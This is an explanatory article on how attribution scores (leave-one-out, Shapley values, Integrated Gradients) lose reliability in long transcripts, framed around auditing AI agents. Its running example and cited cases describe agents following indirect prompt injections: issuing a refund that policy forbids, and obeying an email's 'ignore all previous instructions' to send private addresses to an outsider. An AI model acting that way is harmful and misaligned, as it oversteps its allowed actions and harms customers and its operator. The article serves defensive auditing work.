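# Why attribution becomes less reliable in long contexts, and what this means for auditing AI agents

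## What attribution computes and what an auditor needs from it

An attribution method scores how much each part of a model's input contributed to a chosen output. Researchers first developed these methods for classifiers, to find which pixels led an image network to its label or which words led a text network to its category. They later applied them to large language models, which continue a text one small piece at a time.

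An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It looks up records, opens files, sends messages and issues payments, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. A transcript is the full record of a run, made up of instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and actions. When an agent does something it shouldn't, an auditor has to search the transcript for what led to the action, and attribution scores can narrow that search. In practice the scores are mostly approximations, and several of their errors grow as the text gets longer.

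### A refund that company policy forbids

Suppose a customer asks a customer-service agent about a late parcel, and after working on the request for a long time, the agent issues a refund that company policy does not allow. The transcript up to the refund call contains 200 units and 60,000 tokens. A token is the piece of text that a language model handles at one time, usually a word or part of a word. A unit is any stretch of the transcript that gets its own score. In this example, each unit is a message, a reasoning step or a tool result, with an average length of about 300 tokens. Unit 37 is a tool result that contains ordinary order data and a sentence, planted by an outsider, that instructs the agent to refund the customer in full. Another 163 units stand between that sentence and the refund.

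The case is invented, but its parts are plausible. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refunds a customer who only wanted an update on a delayed shipment. The paper's analysis traced the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores. In another of its test cases, an agent opened an email containing a command to ignore all previous instructions and sent private address data to an outsider. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it also occurs outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

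The auditor of the refund needs to know what prompted it, whether anything else also prompted it, and how certain the answers are. The second question matters most for the repair. If a memory of well-rated refunds would have produced the same refund anyway, the company fixes very little by cleaning its tool results.

An action can also have several correct sources, depending on which aspect of it the auditor means. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026), an agent cancels a flight booking. The decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the user's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the user's request. The relevant units can also play different roles. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a tool result with an injected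 instruction is the root cause of an unsafe action, and a later step connects the two. An auditor who found only the later step would blame it instead of the injected instruction.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor must establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Attribution helps establish only responsibility, and only in part. An auditor determines that the refund was improper by comparing it with the policy. Attribution scores also can't show that the log is complete and unaltered, because they are computed from the transcript as it stands, including any changes someone has made to it.

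### The number to explain

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it, which are its context. The auditor already knows which tokens the agent produced, namely those of the refund call. So the auditor holds them fixed and computes how probable the model made them. The probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a call a with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, and a context C:

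log p(a | C) = log p(a₁ | C) + log p(a₂ | C, a₁) + log p(a₃ | C, a₁, a₂) + …

Now let the auditor run the model with some units removed or masked. One such run is an ablation. Write N for the set of all 200 units and S for the units that remain. The value function gives the number under study for every possible S:

v(S) = log p(a | the units in S)

v(N) is then the log-probability of the refund call given the full transcript, and v(∅) the log-probability with every unit gone. An auditor interested only in the amount of the refund can sum over the tokens of the amount alone, with the earlier tokens of the call left in place. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, a method for tracing generated text to sentences in the context, handle single statements within a longer response in this way.

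Measuring effects in log-probability rather than probability changes how they combine. Suppose two units each multiply the probability of the refund by five, so that it rises from 0.02 to 0.1 with either unit and to 0.5 with both. The two effects add up in log-probability, but in plain probability each unit alone adds 0.08 and both together add 0.48, so the units seem to reinforce each other. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared explanations of the same model's probability, log-odds and yes-or-no decision, and found that they could disagree about the most important feature and even about the sign of a contribution. An audit's scores are therefore incomplete without the value function used to compute them.

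### Three scores

The simplest score is the change in the value function when one unit goes and all the others stay. This is the leave-one-out score:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means that the refund call becomes about twenty times less probable when unit i is missing.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the units to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and noting how much v rises or falls when unit i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With n units:

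φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the units in S come before i in a random order.

Integrated Gradients instead changes the input gradually. This is possible because a language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that we can change by any amount. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each number changes. The gradient at the real input alone can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when a model is already almost certain of its refund call, the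 gradient is close to zero even for the tokens that made it certain.

Their remedy is to start from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and to collect gradients all along the straight line from x′ to the real input x. If F is the output as a function of the embeddings:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here i is a single number in an embedding. A unit's score is the sum of the results for every number in the embeddings of its tokens.

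A function of two inputs is enough to show how the three scores differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, uses f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. In the refund example, x₁ is the planted sentence and x₂ is the memory of well-rated refunds, each present (1) or absent (0). The product is a pure interaction, so the refund happens only if both are present.

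Removing either input takes f from 1 to 0, so each leave-one-out score is 1. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each input averages 1/2. Integrated Gradients follows the path (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. On this path, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂ = α, which integrates to 1/2.

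The table adds two more functions, both with the baseline (0, 0). In x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the interaction term is negative, and either input alone produces the full effect. The cube comes from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019).

| Function and input | Change from baseline | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
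| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) | 216 | 215 and 91 | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |

In every row the Shapley values sum to the total change, v(N) − v(∅). This property is called efficiency. Integrated Gradients has a matching property for its path, called completeness, which means that its scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). Leave-one-out scores have neither property, and here they sum to 2, 0 and 306. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that this failure is common among scores that weight a unit's contributions differently from Shapley values. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the case where every other unit is present.

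Another property, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. A plain gradient violates this on the plateau function that Sundararajan and colleagues use. A companion condition requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

These properties restrict the scores less than one might hope. For the cube, one method's scores satisfy efficiency and the other's satisfy completeness, yet the splits differ. Sundararajan and Najmi find 180 to 36 "a bit more principled" because the function depends only on the sum of its inputs and this split keeps their ratio of five to one. Their preference is reasonable, but efficiency and completeness don't require that split.

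### Four ways a score can mislead

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is error, and some arises because the methods correctly compute different things. It helps an auditor to distinguish four causes of disagreement, because they call for different remedies.

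The target score, the exact quantity that a method is meant to compute, may be wrong for the question. Suppose a second tool result repeats the planted sentence, and either copy is enough to bring about the refund (the middle row of the table). Both leave-one-out scores are correctly zero, because deleting one copy changes nothing, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that unit 37 played no part. The Shapley value can't distinguish this case from one where the refund requires both units, because it gives each unit 1/2 in both cases. More computing power doesn't help, so the auditor has to pick another score or remove units in combination.

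Integrated Gradients may sum gradients at too few points along the path, since a computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a large network. For x₁x₂ with ten equal steps, each evaluated at its far end, both scores are 0.55 instead of 0.5, so they add up to 1.1 when the true change is 1. An auditor can detect this error from that difference, called the completeness gap, but the other three errors produce no such warning. More steps shrink the gap, and 20 to 300 were usually enough for the networks of 2017. A small gap does not show that the individual scores are accurate, because their errors can cancel in the total.

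An unsuitable baseline produces scores that pass every such check. If the baseline in the earlier example, x₁x₂, is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), only x₂ changes along the path, so Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. These scores satisfy completeness, but they measure what x₂ adds once x₁ is present. More generally, a feature that equals its baseline value gets no credit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of images, where a baseline of average pixel values biases the scores against any region that looks average. In the refund case, a baseline transcript that contained the planted sentence would automatically give unit 37 no credit.

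This causes problems when nobody has chosen the baseline deliberately, but a deliberate choice can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan by comparing the applicant with a baseline that shares their unchangeable traits, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit. An auditor could likewise keep the company's standing instructions in the baseline and score the rest.

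Finally, there may be too few samples. An exact Shapley value requires v for every subset of units, and 200 units have 2²⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁶⁰. In practice, people estimate the value by averaging each unit's contributions over random orders. On x₁x₂, a single order gives all the credit to whichever input comes last, so the estimate is (0, 1) or (1, 0) instead of the true (1/2, 1/2). The variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Checking efficiency doesn't reveal this error, because the contributions along any one order add up to the full change. The auditor therefore has to repeat the sampling and see how far the scores move.

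### Dependence on the input, and what lies behind it

If the auditor has avoided all four errors and unit 37 has a high score, the auditor knows that the probability of the refund call depends on unit 37, in the sense defined by the chosen score. This is more informative than a list of passages that would justify a refund. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that cause a model to generate a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support the statement. A policy paragraph on lost parcels might strongly support the refund without having influenced it.

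Attribution does not show how the model got from unit 37 to the refund. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, an interpretability course page, says that attribution shows what the model used, "not how it was processed internally". For Integrated Gradients, this follows from the mathematics. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however different they are inside, so the scores cannot reveal those differences.

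An agent's intent is even harder to infer from attribution scores. One agent might issue the refund because it treats the planted sentence as an order from its employer. Training might have given another such a strong tendency to please customers that the sentence is only a final nudge. Unit 37 could get the same score in both cases. Training is not a unit in the transcript, so it never receives a score, and if the model would have issued the refund whatever the context said, all the scores should be close to zero. Liu and colleagues state a corresponding limit for their own traces, which describe evidence in the visible history but do not establish mechanisms inside the model or assign responsibility to individuals.

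Deleting unit 37 and measuring the change is a real experiment on the model, but it only shows how the model responds to the edited text. Units 38 to 200 stay as they were, including whatever the agent wrote after reading the planted sentence. The leave-one-out score therefore measures what the sentence still contributes at the moment of the refund, given the later text. To learn whether the refund would have happened without the sentence, the auditor has to remove it and rerun the agent from that point.

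## Choosing the units and the kind of score

Long transcripts repeat information. For example, an agent may read an order number in a tool result, copy it into its reasoning, quote it to the customer and pass it to the next tool. Long transcripts also combine information, since a late decision can draw on a policy, a memory and several lookups. Some scores shrink when causes repeat, while others shrink when causes combine. The choice of score therefore matters more as a transcript grows, even if the auditor computes every score exactly.

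### Repeated causes and joint causes

Suppose that m of the 200 units in the refund transcript affect whether the agent issues the refund. For simplicity, let v be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Either any one of the m units is enough, as when m tool results all contain the planted sentence, or all m are required, as when an attacker spreads the instruction over m tool results. Besides the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value, the auditor can compute a single-unit score, v({i}) − v(∅), by giving the model only unit i.

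| m | Any one is enough: leave-one-out | Shapley | Single unit | All are necessary: leave-one-out | Shapley | Single unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over random orders of adding the units. When any one of the m relevant units is enough, the first of them to be added gets all the credit, and when all m are necessary, the last one does. Each of the m is equally likely to be in that position, so each averages 1/m. Irrelevant units get 0 however many there are, so a longer transcript dilutes the exact values only if it contains more relevant units.

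The dilution can still hide a cause. If twenty copies of the planted sentence together raise the probability of the refund from 0.0005 to 0.5, the total change in log-probability is 6.9, and each copy's score is an equal share of that, 0.35. A unit with no copies that made the refund only 1.4 times as probable would get the same score.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for tracing outputs to passages in long contexts, describes both cases. In the first, the question is when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One passage gives the date, and another is an injected instruction to output that same date. Leave-one-out then identifies neither the injected instruction nor the legitimate passage as a source of the answer. In the second, the question is whether Alice is taller than Charlie. One passage compares Alice with Bob and another compares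 Bob with Charlie, so neither supports the answer alone.

Their experiments show the same pattern. They inserted one malicious instruction five times into documents averaging about 11,000 words, split the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to select five. Of the passages selected by leave-one-out, 17% contained part of the instruction, compared with 94% for the single-unit score. Shapley estimates reached 68% with five random orders and 95% with twenty, so the shortfall at five was mostly sampling error. The single-unit score did well because each copy could produce the output on its own. When they instead split an attack into two texts that worked only together, the single-unit score found 14% of the malicious passages in one test and 36% in another. Their own method, which combines all three scores with a search over groups of passages, found 95% and 91%.

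Each score suits a different audit question. Leave-one-out shows whether deleting one unit, and nothing else, would have made the refund less likely. The single-unit score shows whether a text is dangerous by itself, which matters if the same text might turn up in other transcripts. The Shapley value divides the total effect among the units. Leave-one-out takes less compute than the Shapley value but is not a general substitute for it, because *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) proves that the two coincide only in a degenerate case.

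Whether dilution counts as a fault also depends on the purpose. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values to pay the creators of documents, and low scores for duplicates are desirable in that setting because they reward original work. An auditor does not want duplication to lower scores, because twenty copies of an attack are worse than one.

Exact Shapley values can also undervalue joint causes. They average a tool's contribution over subsets of the other tools, and most of those subsets lack the tools it works with, so a tool can be indispensable in combination and still get a low value. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), an agent with all seven tools scored 0.795. With only the tools that had positive exact values, it scored 0.37 or 0.36, depending on how the researchers valued the tools.

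### When repetition and combination occur together

Now suppose the refund requires both the planted sentence and the memory of well-rated refunds, and the transcript contains two copies of each. Deleting any one unit changes nothing, and no unit is enough alone, so leave-one-out and the single-unit score both give all four units 0. Each unit's Shapley value is 1/4. The auditor has to remove both copies of the same text together to find the causes by deletion.

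One published score adds the results of the two simpler tests. For each sentence in an influential part of the transcript, Qian and colleagues compute a "drop", which is the leave-one-out score, and a "hold", which is the log-probability of the action given that sentence alone minus its log-probability given the whole context. They run both tests on the transcript up to and including that part. With the simplified v, an irrelevant sentence gets 0 − 1 = −1. A repeated cause gets 0 + 0 = 0 and a joint cause gets 1 − 1 = 0, so both stand out from irrelevant sentences, whatever the value of m. But the sum can't distinguish repeated causes from joint causes, and in the example with two copies of each cause, all four sentences get −1, the same as irrelevant text. An auditor learns more by reporting the drop and the hold separately.

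Wang and colleagues deal with dilution by averaging only the largest 20% of each unit's contributions. In both cases in the table, a relevant unit contributes 1 in a fraction 1/m of the orders and 0 in the rest. The modified average is therefore 1 when there are up to five relevant units, and 0.25 instead of 0.05 when there are twenty. They call this denoising, but it changes the score being estimated. Even with every possible order included, the result would not be a Shapley value, and the scores would no longer add up to the total change.

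None of these scores distinguishes an original from its copies, because identical units get identical scores in the simplified case. This matters when the auditor wants to know where a value came from. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 73.3% of their system's errors on such questions were choices of a later mention of the right value. In one transcript, a tool result first supplied a ZIP code at step 12, but the system pointed to step 17, where the agent reused it.

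Adding the units in the order they occurred makes the score depend on time. Qian and colleagues do this to find influential parts of a transcript, and record how much the log-probability of the action rises as each part appears. This is equivalent to a Shapley calculation that uses only the chronological order. The first of several copies gets all the credit, which is useful when searching for origins. However, the last of several joint causes gets all the credit, so if the memory came before the planted sentence, the memory would score 0.

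### What counts as one unit

Unit 37 of the refund transcript is a tool result that contains both order data and the planted sentence. If the auditor deletes the whole unit, the refund may become less likely because the agent no longer has the order number. A high score for the unit is therefore not evidence that the planted sentence caused the refund. Smaller units separate the order data from the planted sentence, but there are more of them to score, and single tokens often mean little by themselves.

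Researchers also draw the boundaries between units differently. Chen and colleagues treat a tool call and its result as one unit because they form one interaction with the outside world, while Qian and colleagues count them separately. This choice can change the scores even when the text is the same. Suppose the refund requires both the planted sentence and one copy of the memory, so that each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the auditor cuts the planted sentence into two halves, both necessary, each of the three pieces gets 1/3, and the sentence's total rises to 2/3. If instead either text is enough by itself, the same cut lowers the sentence's total from 1/2 to 1/3. Dividing a transcript by word count makes cuts like this. It is safer to follow boundaries that already exist in the text, and to use the same kinds for every transcript being compared.

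Methods that score tokens must combine those scores to score a whole unit, and the obvious ways of combining them favor units of a particular length. In the invented example below, each token of a log has a meaningless background score of 0.01. The tokens of the tool result also score 0.01, except for 20 tokens of planted text that score 0.5 each. The customer's thank-you message has four tokens that score 0.1 each.

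| Unit | Tokens | Sum | Average | Sum ÷ √length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long log | 2,500 | 25 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Tool result with planted sentence | 400 | 13.8 | 0.035 | 0.69 |
| Thank-you message | 4 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.20 |

Summing the scores ranks the log first, because its 2,500 small scores outweigh 20 large ones. Averaging ranks the thank-you message first, because the ordinary data around the planted text lowers the tool result's average. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages in this way over sentences, which vary less in length than tool results, so the bias is milder.

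Dividing the sum by the square root of the length puts the planted sentence first. Liu and colleagues use this compromise, which improved most of the rankings in their tests. If the background scores are independent and as often negative as positive, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the length, so the division cancels the growth. But Liu and colleagues use the absolute size of gradients, which is never negative, so the background keeps growing even after the division. In the example, a log of more than about 4,800 tokens would score higher than the tool result. The division also breaks completeness, so the scores can rank units but no longer add up to the total change.

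Another option is to take the maximum score within each turn of the conversation. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), a method for tracing claims back through conversations, first scores sentences, which dampens spikes on punctuation and common words, and then gives each turn the score of its strongest sentence. One decisive sentence stays visible in a long turn, but evidence spread thinly over many sentences isn't added together, and a turn with more sentences is more likely to get a high score by chance.

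### Scoring in several passes

An auditor can mix units of different sizes in a single pass. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, start with large units such as paragraphs, then divide only the most important ones into sentences, phrases and finally words. In their example, a model answers where Beyoncé was born. They keep the opening sentence about her profession whole and divide the next one into pieces such as "Born" and "in Houston". Users can also exclude text they aren't interested in, such as punctuation or a prompt template. This option needs care in an audit, because standing instructions may be among the causes of the output.

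The procedure works only if a large unit's score indicates what its parts would score. In *AttriBoT*, a set of techniques for faster leave-one-out scoring, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) assume that removing a paragraph has about the same effect as removing each of its sentences separately and adding up the effects. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, they found a correlation of 0.97 between the paragraph's effect and that sum. This is strong evidence that the assumption holds for ordinary reference text, but there could still be large errors in a few paragraphs, and an attack may be in one of them.

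The assumption can fail when parts of a unit have opposing effects. Suppose the planted sentence in unit 37 raises the log-probability of the refund by 3, and a line in the same tool result that marks the order as ineligible for refunds lowers it by 2.8. If the effects add, the whole unit scores 0.2. A first pass would discard it in favor of any unremarkable paragraph that scores 0.5, and the auditor would never see the sentence's score of 3.

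Repetition can make scores misleading for both paragraphs and sentences. If two copies of the planted sentence are in different paragraphs, each paragraph has a leave-one-out score of 0, and the first pass may discard both. If both copies are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores high, but each sentence scores 0. A sensible precaution is to divide every unit that contains text from outsiders, whatever it scored in the first pass.

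### Which output to score

As with the canceled flight, the tool's name, the order number and the amount in the refund call can have different causes. Scoring the whole call mixes these causes, often in misleading proportions. Suppose the order number has eight digits and appears in only one lookup. Without that lookup, the model has about a one in 100 million chance of guessing the number, so the lookup's leave-one-out score is about 18. If deleting the planted sentence lowers the probability of the refund from 0.5 to 0.02, that sentence's score is only 3.2. An auditor ranking units by these scores would therefore place a harmless lookup far above the attack.

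Dividing by the number of tokens in the output doesn't help with this, because it divides every unit's score by the same amount. It is useful for comparing actions of different lengths. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a defense against prompt injection, divides by length so that it can apply one threshold to many tool calls.

A better remedy is to score only the part of the call that the question is about, as in the earlier example of the refund's amount. If the question is why the agent decided to refund, that part is the tool's name, or even just the token where that name first differs from the other tools' names.

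The auditor can also compare the call a with an alternative action b, using the value function

v(S) = log p(a | the units in S) − log p(b | the units in S)

If b is a status check on the same order, deleting the lookup makes the refund and the status check less probable by about the same factor, so the lookup's score falls to nearly zero. The planted sentence keeps its score because it favors only the refund. What the scores explain depends on the choice of b. They show what led to a refund at all if b is a status check, and what led to the full amount if b is a partial refund.

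Liu and colleagues derive the alternative from the auditor's question. If the question is about a parameter, the alternative is to proceed without committing to the parameter's value. They present the two actions to a model as options A and B, measure its preference, then swap the labels and average the results so that a bias toward one letter doesn't distort the score. The scores are therefore specific to the question, but they explain a preference in a constructed multiple-choice prompt, which may differ from what drove the original call.

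Some commercial models return only text, without probabilities. For these models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure how similar the new output is to the original. They found that some similarity measures produce explanations close to those from log-probabilities. They tested summaries and answers to questions, where similar wording usually means similar content. Tool calls with similar wording can do very different things, since a refund of $10 and a refund of $1,000 differ by only two zeros.

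## Choosing the number of steps in path-based methods

Integrated Gradients avoids evaluating the 2²⁰⁰ subsets that exact Shapley values require, because it follows a single path from the baseline to the real input. A computer can only approximate the integral along that path, which it does by adding up gradients at m points. The difference between this sum and the integral is the discretization error. The auditor has to choose m, and each extra point requires another forward and backward pass through the model.

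### The calculation

For the refund, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Hold the tokens of the refund call fixed, and let F be their log-probability as a function of the embeddings of the 60,000 tokens before them.
2. Choose a baseline embedding for each of those 60,000 tokens, which is a hard choice in its own right.
3. Choose m values of α between 0 and 1. The endpoint rule uses k/m and the midpoint rule uses (k − ½)/m, for k from 1 to m.
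4. For each α, replace every embedding with the blend x′ + α(x − x′). Run the model forward to get F, then backward to get the gradient of F for every number in every embedding.
5. Average the m gradients for each number, and multiply the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add the results within each token, then within each unit.
7. Compare the sum of all scores with F(x) − F(x′).

A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the tokens, so the compute required depends on the number of steps, m, and the length of the transcript, but not on the number of units.

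### How large the error can be

Take one number i in one embedding, and write gᵢ(α) for (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient at point α. The exact score is the area under gᵢ between 0 and 1. The endpoint rule replaces that area with m rectangles of width h = 1/m. Within one rectangle, gᵢ moves away from its sampled value at a rate of gᵢ′, so the missed area is roughly a triangle with base h and height h|gᵢ′|, or ½h²|gᵢ′|. Adding m such triangles gives

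error in score i ≤ max |gᵢ′| / (2m)

For the earlier example x₁x₂, gᵢ = α has a slope of 1, so the error bound for ten steps is 0.05, which equals the difference between the computed 0.55 and the true 0.5. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) derives a version of this bound for steps of unequal width hₖ, ½ Σ |g′(αₖ)| hₖ². The midpoint rule has a smaller bound for smooth functions, max |gᵢ″| / (24m²), because the errors in the two halves of each rectangle mostly cancel.

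The error therefore depends on how abruptly the gradient changes along the path. Suppose the output along the path is sigmoid(100(α − 0.5)), where the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The output stays near 0 until about the middle of the path, then jumps to nearly 1 and stays there. The true change is 1, and the midpoint rule recovers the following amounts.

| Steps | Change recovered |
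|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 21 | 1.27 |
| 40 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

The middle 90% of the jump occurs within about 0.03 of the path's midpoint, so with 20 steps, spaced 0.05 apart, most of the jump can fall between two neighboring points. With 21 steps, one point lands on the steepest part, and the error changes from a shortfall of 29% to an excess of 27%. The error stabilizes only when several points fall within the jump.

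The formulas for the bound show how the error scales, but they don't help choose m here, which has to come from trial runs. The endpoint bound guarantees an error below 5% only with about 9,600 steps, although 40 steps give an error within about 1% under either rule.

The choice of value function also affects how accurate a given number of steps is. If the jump is at 0.52 instead of 0.5, 20 midpoint steps give a total of 1.25 for a true change of 1 in probability. For the logarithm of the same output, they give 51.85 for a true change of 52, because the gradient of the logarithm drops once instead of spiking. However, more than 47 of the 52 accrue while the probability is still below 1%, so the scores mostly explain increases in the refund's probability that still leave it very unlikely.

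### What the completeness gap measures

The completeness gap equals the discretization error for G, the sum of the functions gᵢ over all the numbers in all the embeddings. By the chain rule, G(α) is the rate at which F changes along the path, so its exact integral is F(x) − F(x′). The computed scores add up to the average of G at the m sampled points, and the gap is the difference between that average and the integral. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* to justify using the gap as a stand-in for integration error.

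However, G is a sum over inputs, and an auditor cares about the individual terms. For F = x₁² + 2x₂ − x₂² at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, g₁ is 2α and g₂ is 2 − 2α along the path, so each input has an exact score of 1. Because g₁ and g₂ always sum to G = 2, the gap is zero for any number of steps. But if the gradient is evaluated at the end of each step, one step gives scores of 2 and 0, and ten steps give 1.1 and 0.9. Swain and Singhi note that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error.

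This problem gets worse as the context gets longer. If n scores have independent errors of equal size, the gap grows as the square root of n, while the total absolute error grows as n. Suppose each of the 60,000 token scores is off by 0.001 in a random direction. The gap is then typically about 0.24, and the absolute errors add up to 60. If the log-probability changes by 7, the gap is 3.5% of the change. This satisfies the 5% rule of Sundararajan and colleagues, even though the absolute errors add up to more than eight times the change.

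Independent errors this small would not ruin the audit, because they also largely cancel within each unit. They add up to about 0.017 over a unit of 300 tokens, which is too little to hide a cause that scores 3. Errors shared by the tokens of a unit are more dangerous. If all 300 tokens of one tool result score 0.001 too high, the unit's score is 0.3 too high, and if another tool result's score is too low by the same amount, the gap stays at zero.

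Some methods have a gap of zero by design. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023), a method for reducing noise in explanations of images, divides the actual change in output over each step among the inputs in proportion to their squared gradients. The shares always add up to the change, even when they are wrong. On the function above, a single step gives 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) shows that IDGI remains sensitive to step size. Squaring also removes the sign, so a policy line that counts against the refund gets positive credit in any step where the refund becomes more likely.

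A zero gap is more informative when the method doesn't have to divide a change in output among several components. *IG-Lens* (2026) attributes a prediction to the layers of a model and gives each layer its own segment of the path. A layer's score is the output at the end of its segment minus the output at the start, so a single step is enough to compute it exactly.

Dividing the gap by F(x) − F(x′) can also make a harmless gap look large. If the planted sentence raises the log-probability by 3 and a policy line lowers it by 2.9, the total change is only 0.1, so a harmless gap of 0.05 becomes 50%. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) avoids this by pooling the gaps and the changes over many inputs before dividing. An auditor explaining a single refund can't pool, and should compare the absolute gap with the scores that matter.

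Individual scores can be tested directly by comparing their values at m steps with their values at more steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared scores for an image network with those at 300 steps and chose 128 steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the earth's weather and climate, reports the difference and the correlation between scores at m and 2m steps.

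Neither check can replace the other. If the output along the path is sigmoid(1000(α − 0.5)), midpoint rules with 10 and 20 steps both miss the jump at α = 0.5 and give scores of practically zero. The scores agree, but the gap between their sum and the change in output is the whole change, which reveals the failure.

Correlation also hides errors of scale. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributed a language model's uncertainty about an answer, measured from 0 to 1, to the tokens of the question. It sampled points on the path at random and compared different sample counts on four test questions. With an all-zero baseline, the median rank correlation between the runs was 0.98, but the median gap was 0.64 on that scale. Such scores may still be good enough to decide which units to examine first, but they can't support a claim that the planted sentence accounts for half of the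 effect.

### Whether longer inputs need more steps

All n token embeddings move from the baseline to their real values together. If each travels a distance d, the whole path has length √(d² + d² + …) = d√n, so a 60,000-token transcript has a path ten times as long as a 600-token one. With the same number of steps m, neighboring points on the path are ten times as far apart.

The gradient may also change faster. Writing Δᵢ for xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the slope of G is

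G′(α) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ ∂²F / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Each pair of tokens contributes interaction terms to G′, and there are n² pairs, or 3.6 billion for the refund transcript. If the terms had similar sizes and the same sign, G′ would grow as n². If their signs were random, it would grow only as n. If each token's influence shrank in proportion to 1/n, G′ might not grow at all. Longer inputs could therefore produce more error, but this scaling argument doesn't prove that they do.

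In the sigmoid example, whether a longer context needs more steps depends on how the model combines the tokens. Suppose each of 100 tokens adds an equal amount to the number inside the sigmoid, and together they produce the factor of 100. With 1,000 such tokens, the factor is 1,000, the jump is ten times as narrow, and the same accuracy takes 400 steps instead of 40. If the model averages the tokens instead of adding them, the factor stays at 100 and 40 steps are still enough. Attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens, computes weighted averages, which makes the second case more likely. But a model stacks many attention layers with other operations between them, so the number of steps needed may still grow with context length.

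Published step counts come from much shorter inputs. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) gives 20 to 1,000 as the reference range for Transformers, the architecture of most current language models. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tested nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gap changed little beyond about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen converged more slowly and less steadily, and they used 1,000 steps for it. Their inputs were short commonsense questions and pairs of sentences, so a model's design alone can double the number of steps needed for inputs of similar length.

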